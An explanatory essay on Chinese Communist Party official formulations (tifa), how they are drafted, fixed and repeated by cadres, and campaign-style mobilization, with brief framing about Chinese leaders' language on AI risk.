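# Official formulations (tifa) and campaign-style mobilization in Chinese governance, and what they reveal about AI risk policy

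## The Party, its officials and its set phrases

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs partly through set phrases. When its leaders settle a judgement or a policy, they condense it into a few words, a *tifa* (提法), which historians writing in English usually translate as "formulation". Officials throughout the country then repeat those words exactly. A formulation may appear only in speeches and newspapers, or it may become the slogan of a campaign, a period of months or years in which officials put routine work aside and devote staff, money and political pressure to one task. Foreign scholars and intelligence analysts have studied the phrases since the Cold War, because the leadership argues in private and announces its conclusions in this form. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and other senior leaders use formulations when they talk about the risks of artificial intelligence,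 so people who follow AI now have a reason to study them too.

### A party above a state

China has a premier, ministries, a legislature and courts, and the Party sits above them all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), interlocking Party and government hierarchies run from Beijing down to small towns, and at every level the Party's leader outranks the head of government. For example, a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor.

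Seven men make up the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. They belong to a Politburo of 23, whose members all sit on a Central Committee of 205. The Central Committee meets at least once a year, in a session called a plenum. Every five years a National Party Congress elects a new Central Committee; the next congress is due in the second half of 2027. Authority formally rises from the congress, but in practice most of the direction comes from the top. For example, the Politburo set the month and agenda of the autumn 2026 plenum at a meeting on 30 July, according to *20th CPC Central Committee to hold fifth plenary session in October* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

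Xi has been general secretary since 2012 and also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. His third title, president, carries limited responsibilities. Premier Li Qiang, the Party's second-ranking leader, runs the State Council, a cabinet with 21 ministries, three commissions, the central bank and an audit office. The Party draws up the candidate lists for the National People's Congress, whose nearly 3,000 delegates pass laws and approve the budget each March. Carbon Brief, in *China's political hierarchy*, found one minister from outside the Party as of early 2025, environment minister Huang Runqiu.

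China has four levels of government below the centre: 31 provincial-level governments, some 330 prefectures and cities, around 2,800 counties and urban districts, and the townships. A policy made in Beijing usually reaches the people it affects at one of the bottom two levels, after being handed down three or four times.

The officials at these levels are cadres, people who hold a post in the Party, the state or a public body and whom the Party appoints and assesses. Most Party members are not cadres. *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (Cao, 2026) reports that the Party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025. The Party's Organization Department manages personnel, including roughly 3,000 top officials at the central level, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). Further down, each Party committee manages the leading posts of the level just below it. A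 county Party secretary therefore depends on the city for the next job, and hardly at all on the county's residents.

Superiors set cadres yearly targets for things such as growth, public order and pollution, and compare neighbouring officials on the results. A few targets weigh so heavily that missing one can cancel good marks on the rest. Superiors also judge loyalty, and the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于持之以恒推进全面从严治党若干重大问题的决定* (2026), a resolution on Party discipline that the plenum adopted on 29 October, tightened that part of the appraisal. It requires appraisers to treat "Party spirit" (*dangxing*, roughly loyalty and integrity) as an important part of a cadre's appraisal, to ask superiors, colleagues, subordinates and the public about it, and to use the findings in promotions. Cadres also risk punishment. Disciplinary bodies have sanctioned 7.92 million people since the Party Congress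 of late 2012, including 963 cadres whom the centre manages directly, according to People's Daily's *权威解读五中全会精神，这场发布会信息量很大* (2026), the Party newspaper's summary of the press conference on the plenum.

### Why orders go astray

The Party has so much machinery because leaders in Beijing cannot watch what officials do in each county. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who has other interests and knows things the principal does not, so the principal can never be certain of getting what was ordered. Party leaders have this problem with their cadres, just as a homeowner has it with a builder paid by the day. Wang (2025) explains this in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND.

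The sociologist Xueguang Zhou visited a farming township in northern China several times a year between 2004 and 2015 and watched its cadres deal with whatever higher levels sent down. Zhou's argument in *The Logic of Governance in China* starts from scale, since governing China is comparable to governing all of Europe under one central authority. As an organisation grows, its chain of command lengthens, and people far from the top hold more of the useful knowledge, which they can use to bargain. The length of the chain alone can weaken a policy. To use invented numbers, if each of four handovers kept 90% of what the centre intended, about two thirds would reach the township (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

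The obvious remedies work against each other. If Beijing takes decisions and money away from county and township offices, which have better information, those offices become less able and less willing to solve problems. Giving them more control lets local officials drift from the central line, or seem to, which weakens the centre's authority. Zhou thinks any balance between the two is temporary. Chinese rulers have managed the tension by letting local officials adapt policy in some periods and requiring them to follow it exactly in others, and by relying on informal ties as well as formal rules. Officials also perform the rituals of the official ideology, and this symbolic compliance makes it easier for the centre to tolerate local improvisation. The centre also periodically launches campaigns to reassert its authority.

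On this account, set phrases and campaigns are both responses to the same weakness. One township is limited evidence for a theory of a whole country, and Zhou relies on history and other scholars' work for much of the rest. But the leadership's own complaints fit this account. In the October 2026 resolution, the CPC Central Committee lists formalism, the Party's word for complying on paper or in speech without doing the work, among the serious faults of a minority of members and cadres. People's Daily reports that the resolution also demands an end to cases where officials do not carry out orders or observe bans.

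### Texts with authority

Leaders also have to agree among themselves. They give the most authority, Wang notes, to texts that they have approved collectively after long bargaining. An outsider needs to recognise three of these texts and one kind of meeting:

- A Party Congress report, which the general secretary delivers every five years, sets out how the leadership sees the country and what general line it will follow. A committee drafts it over about a year and takes in several thousand suggested revisions.
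- A plenum communiqué announces what the Central Committee decided behind closed doors. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) shows the style. In a single sentence the Committee credits the Politburo with more than a dozen achievements, among them "implementing the Five-Sphere Integrated Plan and the Four-Pronged Comprehensive Strategy". Each of those names abbreviates a list that cadres are supposed to know.
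- A five-year plan sets economic and social goals for the whole country, and it starts in the Party. The Central Committee adopted the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) for the 2026–2030 plan on 23 October 2025. The legislature's vote on a plan comes the following March.
- A Politburo study session is a lecture and discussion for the top leaders on one subject, often with a scholar as lecturer. The general secretary's remarks there serve as guidance to everyone below. Xi used the session of December 2020 to tell colleagues to put equal emphasis on development and security.

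Lower levels of the Party copy these study sessions. Party rules of 2017 require every Party committee to hold them, and ordinary members must attend at least one every quarter. The Party has more than 5.4 million primary-level organisations, so a phrase that starts in the Politburo can reach a very large number of meetings.

Foreigners see little of the meetings themselves. For most meetings, they have only the readout, an official news summary. The four-day plenum of October 2025 also published documents, but Chatham House's *China’s leaders’ meeting confirms Xi’s authority* (2025) still called it a "rare glimpse" of how the Party manages people and money.

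### What counts as a formulation

A formulation, in the strict sense, is a fixed phrase stating a judgement or policy, which Party leaders approve and officials must repeat word for word. Li Chi, who pioneered the English-language study of the subject in the 1950s, compared such phrases to the "hard and dark knots" in the bark of a tree. Wang offers four tests for identifying one. It expresses a political judgement in wording that nobody may paraphrase. Its authority can be traced clearly to Party leaders or institutions. Party organs receive it through restricted documents or the open press. And it often states a contradiction between two aims, or presents one as resolved, in the manner of Marxist dialectics. The "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which the leadership endorsed collectively in 2020, passes all four tests. However, Wang calls identifying formulations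 an art and does not claim that the list is complete.

The ban on paraphrase is the hardest of these for an outsider to take seriously. Party theorists hold that a formulation is scientifically exact, so that even a slight change in wording greatly alters the theory. In April 1953 the Central Committee told all Party committees, ministries and newspapers to replace the phrase "technology leans to one side" with "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union", though a foreign reader might have thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

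Ordinary slogans can be just as catchy, but they lack the line of authority, and a popular slogan that no leader has approved may even look like a challenge to the leaders. An everyday expression can also become a formulation. "Speaking politics" (*jiang zhengzhi*) once meant only discussing politics. According to China Media Project's *Speaking Politics 讲政治*, Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, turned it into a demand in 1995 that cadres keep in step with the Central Committee, and under Xi it amounts to an instruction to follow Xi. ChinaFile's *Watchwords* concedes that such phrases sound like stiff nonsense to most Chinese people as well as to foreigners, but leaders choose them deliberately as political signals.

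A formulation can appear in a law without creating a legal duty. Article 13 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 opens with the development-and-security formulation, but that clause by itself obliges no company to do anything. Other articles set out duties for firms that handle data, and a firm that neglects them can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. A policy document, such as a five-year plan or a ministry's notice, falls between a formulation and a law. It is full of formulations, but a serious one also assigns tasks to named agencies and gives them deadlines. A formulation alone has no budget and no court enforces it, but every cadre whose superiors are judging loyalty pays attention to it.

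### From mass movements to managed campaigns

Campaign-style mobilization suspends normal bureaucratic routine to concentrate staff, money and political pressure on one task for a limited time. Under Mao Zedong the Party did this by stirring up the population at large, which led to the two great disasters of its rule. Zhou puts the deaths in the Great Leap Forward and the famine of 1959–1962 at more than thirty million, and the Cultural Revolution brought persecution and turmoil to millions more. Mao's successors turned away from mass mobilization. In December 1978 a Central Committee plenum declared that the era of turbulent mass class struggle was essentially over, and in August 1980 Deng Xiaoping told the Politburo that mass movements had never succeeded in educating people or reforming institutions. The Party later condemned the formulation "taking class struggle as the key link" as an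 error. It still used campaigns, however, and in 1983, with Deng's backing, the police and courts began a nationwide drive against crime. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry uses the term "managed campaigns" for drives that officials run through the bureaucracy rather than through mass upheaval. The Xinhua text of the October 2026 communiqué mentions a mild example, a study campaign that year to teach cadres the "correct view of performance".

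### Bottom-line thinking

Bottom-line thinking (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维) is Xi's formulation for preparing for the worst case while working for the best. Xi has used it since the start of his first term, and in January 2019 made it the theme of a session for provincial and ministerial leaders on preventing major risks. It belongs with the "overall national security concept", which Xi introduced in April 2014 and which Wang describes as stretching national security to cover new domains such as the economy and society. The original eleven fields included nuclear safety as well as science and technology. When security covers that much, almost any official can have a worst case to prepare for, and the same phrase can appear in a speech on bank debt or on floods.

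That breadth makes the phrase hard to interpret. Wang, who defends the close reading of formulations, grants that it can show what the Party has decided and sometimes why, but rarely what its leaders will do next. Does repeating a risk-prevention phrase predict action, such as agencies, budgets, binding rules and penalties? And when China's leaders apply bottom-line language to AI, are they repeating words that the Party eventually applies to every field, or do they believe that an AI disaster is improbable but would be damaging enough to justify costly preparation?

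## How an official formulation is drafted, approved and fixed

Party leaders settle many formulations while they are drafting the documents that will carry them. The scholar Wu Guoguang, who took part in this work in the 1980s, calls the process "documentary politics". A leader's opinion binds colleagues only after they have endorsed it in writing, so anyone who wants to change policy has to get the change into a text. Wang sets out Wu's account in five steps:

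1. Leaders choose a drafting team.
2. They give the team political guidance.
3. The team does its research and writes a draft.
4. Leaders and other interested officials comment, and the team revises, often at length.
5. The responsible body, typically the Politburo, approves the text, and the Party then circulates it.

### From drafting team to approval

Holly Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* shows why it matters who heads the drafting team. In December 2001, the Politburo Standing Committee decided to set up a drafting group for the report to the November 2002 Congress. Hu Jintao, the incoming general secretary, headed the drafting, and Jiang Zemin, the outgoing leader, delivered the report. Ten years later, Xi headed the drafting and Hu delivered the report. Both reports therefore had to suit the outgoing leader as well as the incoming one. There was no incoming leader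 in 2022, and Snape assumed that Xi had headed the drafting of the report he delivered, though official accounts left this open.

A leader can guide the report before there is any draft by airing ideas in speeches, so that colleagues get used to them. Jiang explained the "Three Represents", a formulation about whose interests the Party stands for, at greatest length in a speech on 1 July 2001, more than a year before the Congress adopted it.

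Revision is slow, and the record of it is not very reliable. According to party media, the 2013 economic reform decision took 200 days to draft, and drafters repeatedly sent the text to Xi, who returned it with changes. Party media also credit Xi with the decision's best-known change of wording, which gave the market a "decisive role". Wang suspects that flattery has inflated Xi's part. Drafters consult only people the leadership has selected. Their discussion is probably less frank than in Wu's day, because members now have to show that they agree with Xi's current line even while they debate.

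A leader can reject a phrase as late as the approval stage. Mao ruled in 1953 that no document could go out in the Central Committee's name unless he had seen it. In early 1975 the radical propagandist Yao Wenyuan wanted a campaign against "empiricism", a useful charge against officials who cared more about practical work than about theory. According to Xinhua's later account, Yao had the phrase added to one of the agency's drafts and sent it to Mao, hoping to issue it as a central document. Mao changed the target to "revisionism", which covered dogmatism as well as empiricism, and Yao's campaign lost its backing.

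The clearest record of people choosing a phrase concerns the Central Political Reform Research Group, which the leadership set up in 1986 to work out how to separate the Party from the government. Two participants, Wu Wei and Wu Guoguang, have separately described its work. The members first agreed on the motive, method and aim of the reform. They then decided they needed a single phrase to sum it up and argued over candidates for two days before settling on "building a socialist democracy" (建设社会主义民主政治). The phrase went into the Party Congress report of 1987.

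In this case the wording recorded a decision already made, but did not protect it. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary who delivered that report, lost power in 1989, and in 2017 the Party wrote into its charter a mandate to "lead everything", nearly the opposite of what the group had planned.

### Phrases that rise from below

People outside the drafting team can supply a phrase too. Scholars at the Central Party School, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and similar institutions write reports for internal circulation and prepare lectures for the Politburo's study sessions. He Yiting, then a vice president of the Central Party School, wrote in 2018 that internal publication was the most important way for the school's experts to advise decision-makers. In China Heritage's *Watching China Watching (III)*, Geremie Barmé describes think tanks and advisers competing to coin formulations.

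"World-class military" (世界一流军队) probably started this way. Xi announced it in early 2016 as a goal for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and it went into the Congress report of 2017. But an authoritative military textbook had already set the goal of a "world-class air force" in 2013, and air force theorists offered the same goal as their answer to Xi's call for a "strong military dream". Wang concludes that Xi's phrase very likely grew out of their research. The evidence is the phrases' similarity and timing, since no outsider has the paperwork. On this account, Xi supplied a broad ambition, air force specialists turned it into a standard for their own service, and Xi then extended that standard to all the services.

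Phrases can also come from scholars speaking in public. The anthropologist Fei Xiaotong coined "pluralistic unity" (*duoyuan yiti*) in a lecture in Hong Kong in 1988. Robert Barnett, in an essay in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, writes that the concept has since framed most official statements about the Chinese state and its non-Chinese peoples.

### Internal and open channels

Drafts and rival proposals circulate in internal (*neibu*, 内部) channels, which are restricted but not classified. Wang compares the documents in them to papers that American agencies mark "for official use only". A separate classified system has three levels of secrecy, and outsiders know little about it. No one in the internal system can read everything in it, because each work unit has its own compartments. Inside them, cadres can dispute policy without the public finding out. Once the leaders have reached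 a consensus, or at least want to present one, they release it in the open (*gongkai*, 公开) channels of newspapers, broadcasts and published documents.

Cadres also learn from internal channels what the new words mean. After the Party Congress of 1982, the army newspaper's press compiled a list of new formulations from the Congress documents, with a short explanation of each. A Party school in Xinjiang reprinted the list in September 1983, and a local Party office was still copying it for propaganda staff in June 1987. Wang thinks the Party has probably replaced these newsletters but almost certainly still runs a similar system.

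Practised readers judge the authority of an open publication by the outlet, the type of article and the byline. *People's Daily* ranks first among newspapers. Wu Guoguang, who ran its commentary department in the 1980s, called it a "vehicle of command". Its editorials (*shelun*) rank highest, followed by articles signed "commentator" and then ordinary articles. Editorials and commentator articles both express views that the Central Committee has approved. Other Party papers seem to follow the same order.

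Some bylines are pen names that indicate the kind of article. *People's Daily* uses "Ren Zhongping" for especially authoritative pieces aimed at general readers and "Zhong Sheng" for warnings about foreign affairs. The choice of outlet is also informative, because government news tends to appear first in Xinhua and ideological guidance first in *People's Daily*. In March 2024, for example, *People's Daily* ran an article by the foreign ministry's Party committee explaining the doctrine behind China's diplomacy, and Xinhua republished it that afternoon.

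A July 2015 article shows how a reader applies the ranking. Qu Qingshan, who directed the Central Committee's Party history office, explained how older phrases about reviving the nation had led to Xi's "Chinese Dream". Hardly anyone was better placed to explain this, but Qu signed the article personally and published it in *Beijing Daily*, which belongs to the city's Party committee. Wang therefore reads it as the view of one influential official. Top leaders may well have agreed with Qu, but the article did not commit them to his account the way a *People's Daily* editorial would have.

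The ranking is a rule of thumb. In 1975 an American intelligence analyst complained that the Party's official newspaper sometimes printed opposing articles on one subject in the same issue. Wang argues that the signal has become stronger under Xi, who has tightened control of Party media and left commercial media less room.

### Testing Wang's four marks

Wang's four identifying marks of an official formulation are a line of authority, distribution to Party organs, a contradiction that the phrase states or resolves, and fixed wording. Some of these work better than others when applied to real phrases.

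The authority behind "world-class air force" can be traced no higher than the air force. Party committees in the armed services may coin formulations for their own plans, but in 2020 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, criticized committees where each new team introduced its own. Wang advises caution with such phrases until the central authorities adopt them. "World-class military" needs no such caution because it appears in a Party Congress report.

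The phrase that the 1986 group chose differs from the ones it rejected in that it was distributed. Some of the rejected phrases may have described the reform better, but cadres never received them and so could not act on them. By contrast, after the 2022 Congress the Party committee of the national planning commission told members to familiarise themselves with the new formulations in the report.

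The contradiction test is the weakest because it fits only some formulations. In 2017 Xi announced a new "principal contradiction" in Chinese society, between people's growing need for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate development", and here the contradiction itself is the formulation. Other formulations are meant to resolve a contradiction, often with the word *tongchou* (统筹), which means planning several things as a single whole. For example, the five-year plan for 2021–2025 called for integrating "war and construction", meaning readiness to fight soon and the slower work of building up forces. But "world-class military" is a single goal with no competing aim. Wang writes in one place that formulations "necessarily" engage with competing ideas and in another that they "often" resolve contradictions, and "often" fits these examples better.

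That leaves fixed wording, the mark that catches out even experienced cadres.

### Why nobody may shorten a phrase

In November 2019 *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, printed a student's question about why it was wrong to say that the Party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". Zhang Zhiming, who headed the school's department of Party building, replied that the Central Committee did not use this formulation. The correct one was much longer and described a change from a party that led the people in the struggle to seize national power to a party that governs the country and holds power for a long time. Zhang said that cadres must not shorten it and that doing so broke Party discipline.

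The short version implies that the Party has stopped being revolutionary, though a foreign reader could take it for a fair summary. Under Xi, the Party was insisting that it was still revolutionary as well as governing. Two former general secretaries, Jiang and Hu, had used the short version, so a cadre could break the rule by repeating what they used to say. By the ranking of outlets, Zhang's answer was only one influential official's opinion, but Wang gives it more weight because Zhang attributed the criticism to Xi and because Snape's research on the Party connects it to a wider change of policy.

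The order of April 1953 against "technology leans to one side" had far more authority, because the Central Committee issued it. Judging only from the wording, the leaders may have disliked the old phrase because it sounded like taking the Soviet side on technology in general. The replacement told people to learn the Soviet Union's "advanced" science and technology, which left room to ignore whatever was not advanced. A correction that looks pedantic can alter an instruction in this way.

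Officials enforce the rule through routine checks. Staff of the national legislature check that documents use formulations exactly as the Party announced them. In 2020, an editor advised military journals to compare every major formulation with Party documents and the central media. At Shandong Jianzhu University, propaganda staff check the university's newspaper for inaccurate terms after its own editors have finished.

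Party theorists justify all this by saying that formulations are scientifically exact. A simpler reason is that fixed wording stays intact as it passes through the many levels of government between Beijing and a township. If officials at each level could put a policy into their own words, small changes would accumulate.

The rule protects a formulation's wording better than its meaning, which may still change. The same American analyst noted in 1975 that certain catchphrases meant different things at different times, and "speaking politics" has had at least three meanings while being written with the same Chinese characters.

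### Control of wording as a form of power

Michael Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) gives a less flattering explanation for the Party's care over words. In a passage that Barnett quotes in the China Heritage essay, it describes regulated language as "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state". Officials had a saying that a formulation off by one millimetre would make the theory wrong by a thousand kilometres. Schoenhals argues that leaders approve a phrase because they judge it useful and clever, and that when they call it "scientific" they mean it works well as a political tool.

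Much of the evidence comes from circulars in which the authorities tell officials which terms to use and which to drop. Schoenhals thinks these circulars do more to shape political language than ideology does. If so, the people who write the circulars, distribute them and check that others comply also have power over language. The ghost-writer Hu Qiaomu, whom Deng Xiaoping called the Party's leading wordsmith, oversaw *People's Daily* in the 1950s. In 1955 a junior editor brought Hu the paper every morning and wrote down his criticisms over breakfast.

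This control extends to words that people may not use. Qian Gang, the journalist who wrote *Watchwords* for the China Media Project at the University of Hong Kong, sorts political terms on a four-colour scale. Deep-red terms, such as "class struggle", are left over from Mao's time, and light-red terms are the current official vocabulary. Light-blue terms are common in the media, but top leaders rarely use them. Deep-blue terms, such as "separation of powers" and "nationalization of the armed forces", are off limits. Someone who wants to put the army under the state instead of the Party therefore has no permitted name for the proposal.

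Schoenhals's argument needs qualifying, because leaders can fix a phrase's wording and still lose control over who uses it. In March 1979 Deng laid down the "Four Basic Principles", which included Party leadership and the socialist path, to mark the limits of reform. According to Qian, opponents of reform then used the principles against Deng's own allies, first to help force out Hu Yaobang as general secretary in 1987 and then to force out Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Zhao had kept the phrase prominent in the 1987 Congress report because he feared attack.

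Scholars had been studying these phrases for more than thirty years when Schoenhals wrote. In the 1950s Li Chi traced their use to Mao, who used slogans to stir people up and then direct their energy towards particular policies. Wang also relies on Franz Schurmann's *Ideology and Organization in Communist China* (1966), particularly for the point that leaders use compliance with set phrases to confirm that they control the bureaucracy. Cold War analysts, many of them in Hong Kong, Taiwan or the American intelligence agencies, compared newspapers and broadcasts to find small changes in wording. They reasoned that because the Party controlled the media, such changes probably reflected a change in the Party.

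Schoenhals studied wording as closely as the analysts did, but he wanted to know how controlling language helped leaders rule, while the analysts mostly wanted to know what leaders had decided. Their work may not be closely linked, since Barnett points out that Schoenhals does not mention the analysts in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

### Exact words and loose orders

China's leaders choose their words carefully, yet they often give vague orders. Since 2016 the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang has argued that the centre deliberately mixes clear and ambiguous directives. Ang calls directives "red" if they forbid something, "black" if they authorise it, and "grey" if they leave it unclear what officials may do. Scholars of Chinese bureaucracy had long assumed that Beijing issued broad guidelines and catchy slogans and left local officials to fill in the rest, but Ang doubted that anyone could run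 so large a country that way.

The history of rural enterprises shows why a government might want all three. In 1979 the State Council neither endorsed nor banned enterprises run by farming communes, but told local governments to explore what suited their conditions within socialist principles. Some experimented, and the results surprised leaders in Beijing. In 1984 they clearly endorsed collective enterprises, whose number then jumped nationwide. The government took the opposite approach to water in 2011, when it capped national consumption at 670 billion cubic metres a year, divided the cap into quotas and counted compliance in officials' appraisals.

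*Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a project that includes Ang, extends the scheme to 337,056 central laws, regulations and ministry rules from October 1949 to March 2023. It adds two colours, "yellow" for orders that officials must carry out under pressure and "charcoal" for orders that state a clear aim but urge flexible means. Three trained coders labelled about 6,000 paragraphs. In the last round of training, their agreement reached 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team then trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest. The model gave the right colour 87.5% of the time when choosing among the four kinds of positive directive.

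In the technology fields, the centre has usually made clear that it wants progress but left the method open. Flexible means scored 0.91 out of 1 for both digital transformation and scientific innovation.

On that evidence, leaders seem to leave the method open on purpose. When they do not yet know what will work, they can let localities experiment, and careless drafting alone would not explain why flexible wording is so concentrated in new technologies. The case is weaker for grey directives, where even the aim is unclear. Local officials then have to guess what their superiors want and may be blamed if they guess wrong. Sun and colleagues coded texts, not motives, so their data cannot distinguish deliberate ambiguity from a compromise between ministries that failed to agree. Their corpus also covers only central documents, so it does not show what local governments did with the freedom.

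Sun and colleagues code ideological slogans, along with background information and personnel notices, as text that gives officials no instructions. By that standard, a formulation on its own is not an order, however carefully the leaders worded it. The orders come in the surrounding document, and officials have traditionally had to follow the spirit of most central documents more than the letter. A cadre may therefore have to repeat a phrase exactly but have considerable freedom in how to act on it.

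## How repeating a formulation tests and disciplines officials

Once a leader has announced a formulation, other officials have to show where they stand on it, mainly by repeating it in speeches, reports and newspaper articles. This practice is known as *biaotai* (表态), or public endorsement. If Xi tells a meeting that China faces "profound changes unseen in a century", a cadre who uses those words in the next speech sides with Xi as well as with the assessment. Wang describes this as a cycle of call and response between the leader and officials. A weak or discordant response suggests that the leadership has not agreed, so foreigners can use endorsements to guess at disputes in the internal channels.

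The Party inspects and tests members at the provincial level on what they have studied. Under Xi, Party regulations also require checks that Party bodies' documents agree with the leadership's authoritative texts, including Xi's speeches.

### The choices open to an official

In *Slogan Politics* (2020), Jinghan Zeng writes that when a top leader puts forward an important phrase, an official can repeat it, quietly decline to repeat it, or openly oppose it by endorsing a different one. Open opposition has been very rare since Jiang Zemin's time as general secretary, which ended in 2002. Quiet resistance is also risky. Wang argues that Party tradition has no place for a loyal opposition, so anything short of loud endorsement can look like defiance of both the policy and the leader.

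Officials can more safely avoid repeating a formulation when the top leaders are divided. Those leaders can keep a colleague's phrase out of the documents they approve collectively, and lower-ranking cadres then receive mixed signals or can appeal to a phrase that another leader prefers. According to Wang, a plenum in 1978 replaced Mao's view that the world was in an age of "war and revolution" with "peace and development are the theme of the times". Leaders kept disputing the point, and even Deng had to wait until 1987 for the new phrase to appear in a Party Congress report.

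Open defiance can also show strength. Cheung's *Factional Model-making in China* describes members of the elite who promoted model localities that contradicted current policy, such as Nanjie, a village in Henan that became a showcase for re-collectivization. If they flouted the Party line in public and went unpunished, others could see that they had power. Cheung's history of the tactic stops in 2012.

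Zeng also documents a subtler response, in which officials repeat the phrase and supply its meaning. Zeng mainly argues that Xi's best-known foreign policy concepts, including the Belt and Road Initiative, began as slogans without a blueprint. Leaders use such slogans to declare intentions and as propaganda. They also use them to assert their authority and test support for it, since officials who repeat a slogan signal loyalty to its "owner". The slogans are also a way to invite scholars and officials to work out what they should mean in practice. These scholars and officials have their own interests, and in time they used the Belt and Road to justify almost every relevant project they had planned. Cheng and Zeng (2023), in *"Digital Silk Road" as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy*, make the same case about the initiative's digital offshoot.

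If a port company and an inland province both repeat a phrase because each hopes to get money for its own project, the leader has their endorsements but little agreement. This complicates the idea of call and response, in which Wang treats wide repetition as a sign that a leader can drive policy.

### Development and security, 2002–2022

Wang's fullest example of the cycle concerns the order of the Party's priorities. In 2002 Jiang declared that development "must be the party's top priority for governance and national rejuvenation", a formulation Wang calls "development first". The Congress reports of 2002 and 2007 repeated it word for word, and those of 2012 and 2017 included it with some changes.

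Xi began trying to raise security to the same level in 2014. In the April speech that introduced the overall national security concept, and in two more prominent speeches in May and November, Xi tried out several phrases:

- "development is the foundation of security, and security is the prerequisite for development"
- "equal emphasis on development and security"
- "integrated approach to the two major issues of development and security"

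In none of these speeches did Xi appeal to development first.

The response was uneven. The plenum communiqué of October 2015 and the five-year plan for 2016–2020 both still put development first. The communiqué acknowledged that the Party also had to attend to security, but not how high a priority it was. Party media did not promote any of Xi's trial phrases widely. Even Xi's own report to the 2017 Congress put development first, though he was working to change that priority. Wang infers that other leaders probably opposed the change and that cadres, who had no clear signal from the top, quietly held back.

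In 2020 the leadership settled on the phrase "integrated approach to development and security" and promoted it at that autumn's plenum, in the five-year plan for 2021–2025 and at several Politburo meetings. Party media announced that integrating development and security had entered the guiding ideology of a five-year plan for the first time.

Wang also searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure database to count how often Chinese newspapers used the settled phrase. It appeared twice from 2002 to 2016, then 47 times in 2017, 54 times in 2018 and 40 times in 2019. The count rose to 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

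The counts are strong evidence of the rollout but weaker evidence of the resistance before it. Wang's figures cover only the exact string 统筹发展和安全. Xi's third trial phrase, 统筹发展安全两件大事, lacks the character for "and" (和), so a newspaper that repeated it would not appear in the figures. The 47 uses in 2017 also show that the final wording was circulating three years before the leadership promoted it. The case for resistance therefore depends mainly on the collective documents of 2015 and 2016, where other leaders could have adopted Xi's ordering but did not.

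Xi's report to the 2022 Congress kept a slightly revised version of the development-first formulation. Party writers have since settled on calling development the "first priority" (第一要务) and national security the "top priority" (头等大事), with the integrated phrase covering both. Wang sees parity between the two, although someone who looked only at the newspaper counts would have concluded that security had won.

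### How far silence can be read

The method has a serious weakness, which Wang acknowledges. An analyst in 2014 could not have said confidently that Xi was failing to get a new policy adopted. Officials seldom repeated the wording of three speeches, perhaps because colleagues were resisting. It was equally possible that Xi was still choosing the words, or that nobody had yet asked officials to repeat them. Analysts could recognise the silence only after it ended in 2020, when they could look back over the six-year gap.

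That also means the method works best on phrases that eventually succeed. If Xi had dropped the idea in 2016, the gap would never have closed and the trial phrases would now look like passing remarks. Knowing how often silence means resistance would require a list of the phrases that leaders tried and abandoned, and those are the hardest to find.

Loud repetition can also mislead observers. In June 2003 Chinese media began promoting a campaign to study Jiang's "Three Represents". Hu had replaced Jiang as general secretary only months earlier and had just led a "people's war" against SARS, so the campaign raised questions about whether Jiang was reasserting influence. In *Studying the Three Represents*, Fewsmith found that the campaign had been in preparation for a long time, so its timing did not prove that Jiang was making a comeback.

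Counting words within a single document is even less reliable. Many English-language analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and some concluded that it now mattered more than other policy areas. Wang objects that such a count doesn't show how anyone responded. The more important evidence is whether a phrase spreads from leaders' documents to other people's. The Party's own *Study Times* warned in 2012 that readers who count words may wrongly conclude that issues mentioned less often are unimportant, and then carry out policy badly.

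### Who praises the leader most

Praise is easy to give, so a leader needs some way to tell loyal officials from those who merely sound loyal. Victor Shih's *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008) argues that extravagant public praise can do this because it is risky for the official. After Mao's death the Party adopted norms against personality cults, and colleagues may despise anyone who flatters a leader shamelessly. If the leader falls, a rival coalition is also unlikely to take in someone who grovelled to him. An official who accepts both risks is probably loyal. A leader can launch a campaign around a slogan to find out which officials will accept them.

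Shih tested this on the official newspapers of 22 provinces from 2000 to 2004. Provincial propaganda departments control these papers directly, so the number of articles about a slogan is a reasonable measure of how eagerly the province's leaders endorse it. Provinces run by Jiang's protégés were more likely to echo the "Three Represents". The sample left out some important places, including Guangdong and Tianjin.

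Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* (2016) used similar methods for 2005 to 2012 and got the opposite result. Zeng covered every province-level unit except Shandong, for a total of 240 "province-years" (one province in one year). For each, Zeng counted newspaper articles that mentioned the "Three Represents" or either of two slogans associated with Hu, the "Scientific Outlook on Development" and "Harmonious Society". Interest in all three slogans rose and fell over time, so Zeng measured how many standard deviations each province was from that year's average.

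A province's paper published 0.23 standard deviations fewer articles about Hu's Scientific Outlook if the Party secretary or the governor was a protégé of Hu. Zeng describes this as 22.6% fewer articles, mistaking standard deviations for percentages. Judging by the spread of article counts over the whole period, the gap averages at most about 57 articles a year, or 12% of the mean of 459. The effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when Zeng counted how many of the two leaders had ties to Hu, instead of whether either did.

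Zeng found larger gaps for the "Shanghai Gang", officials who had risen through their association with Jiang in that city. Their provinces published 0.44 standard deviations less about Jiang's slogan and 0.46 less about Hu's Scientific Outlook. However, these officials held one of the two top posts in only 16 of the 240 province-years. Ties to either leader made no detectable difference to how much provinces published about "Harmonious Society".

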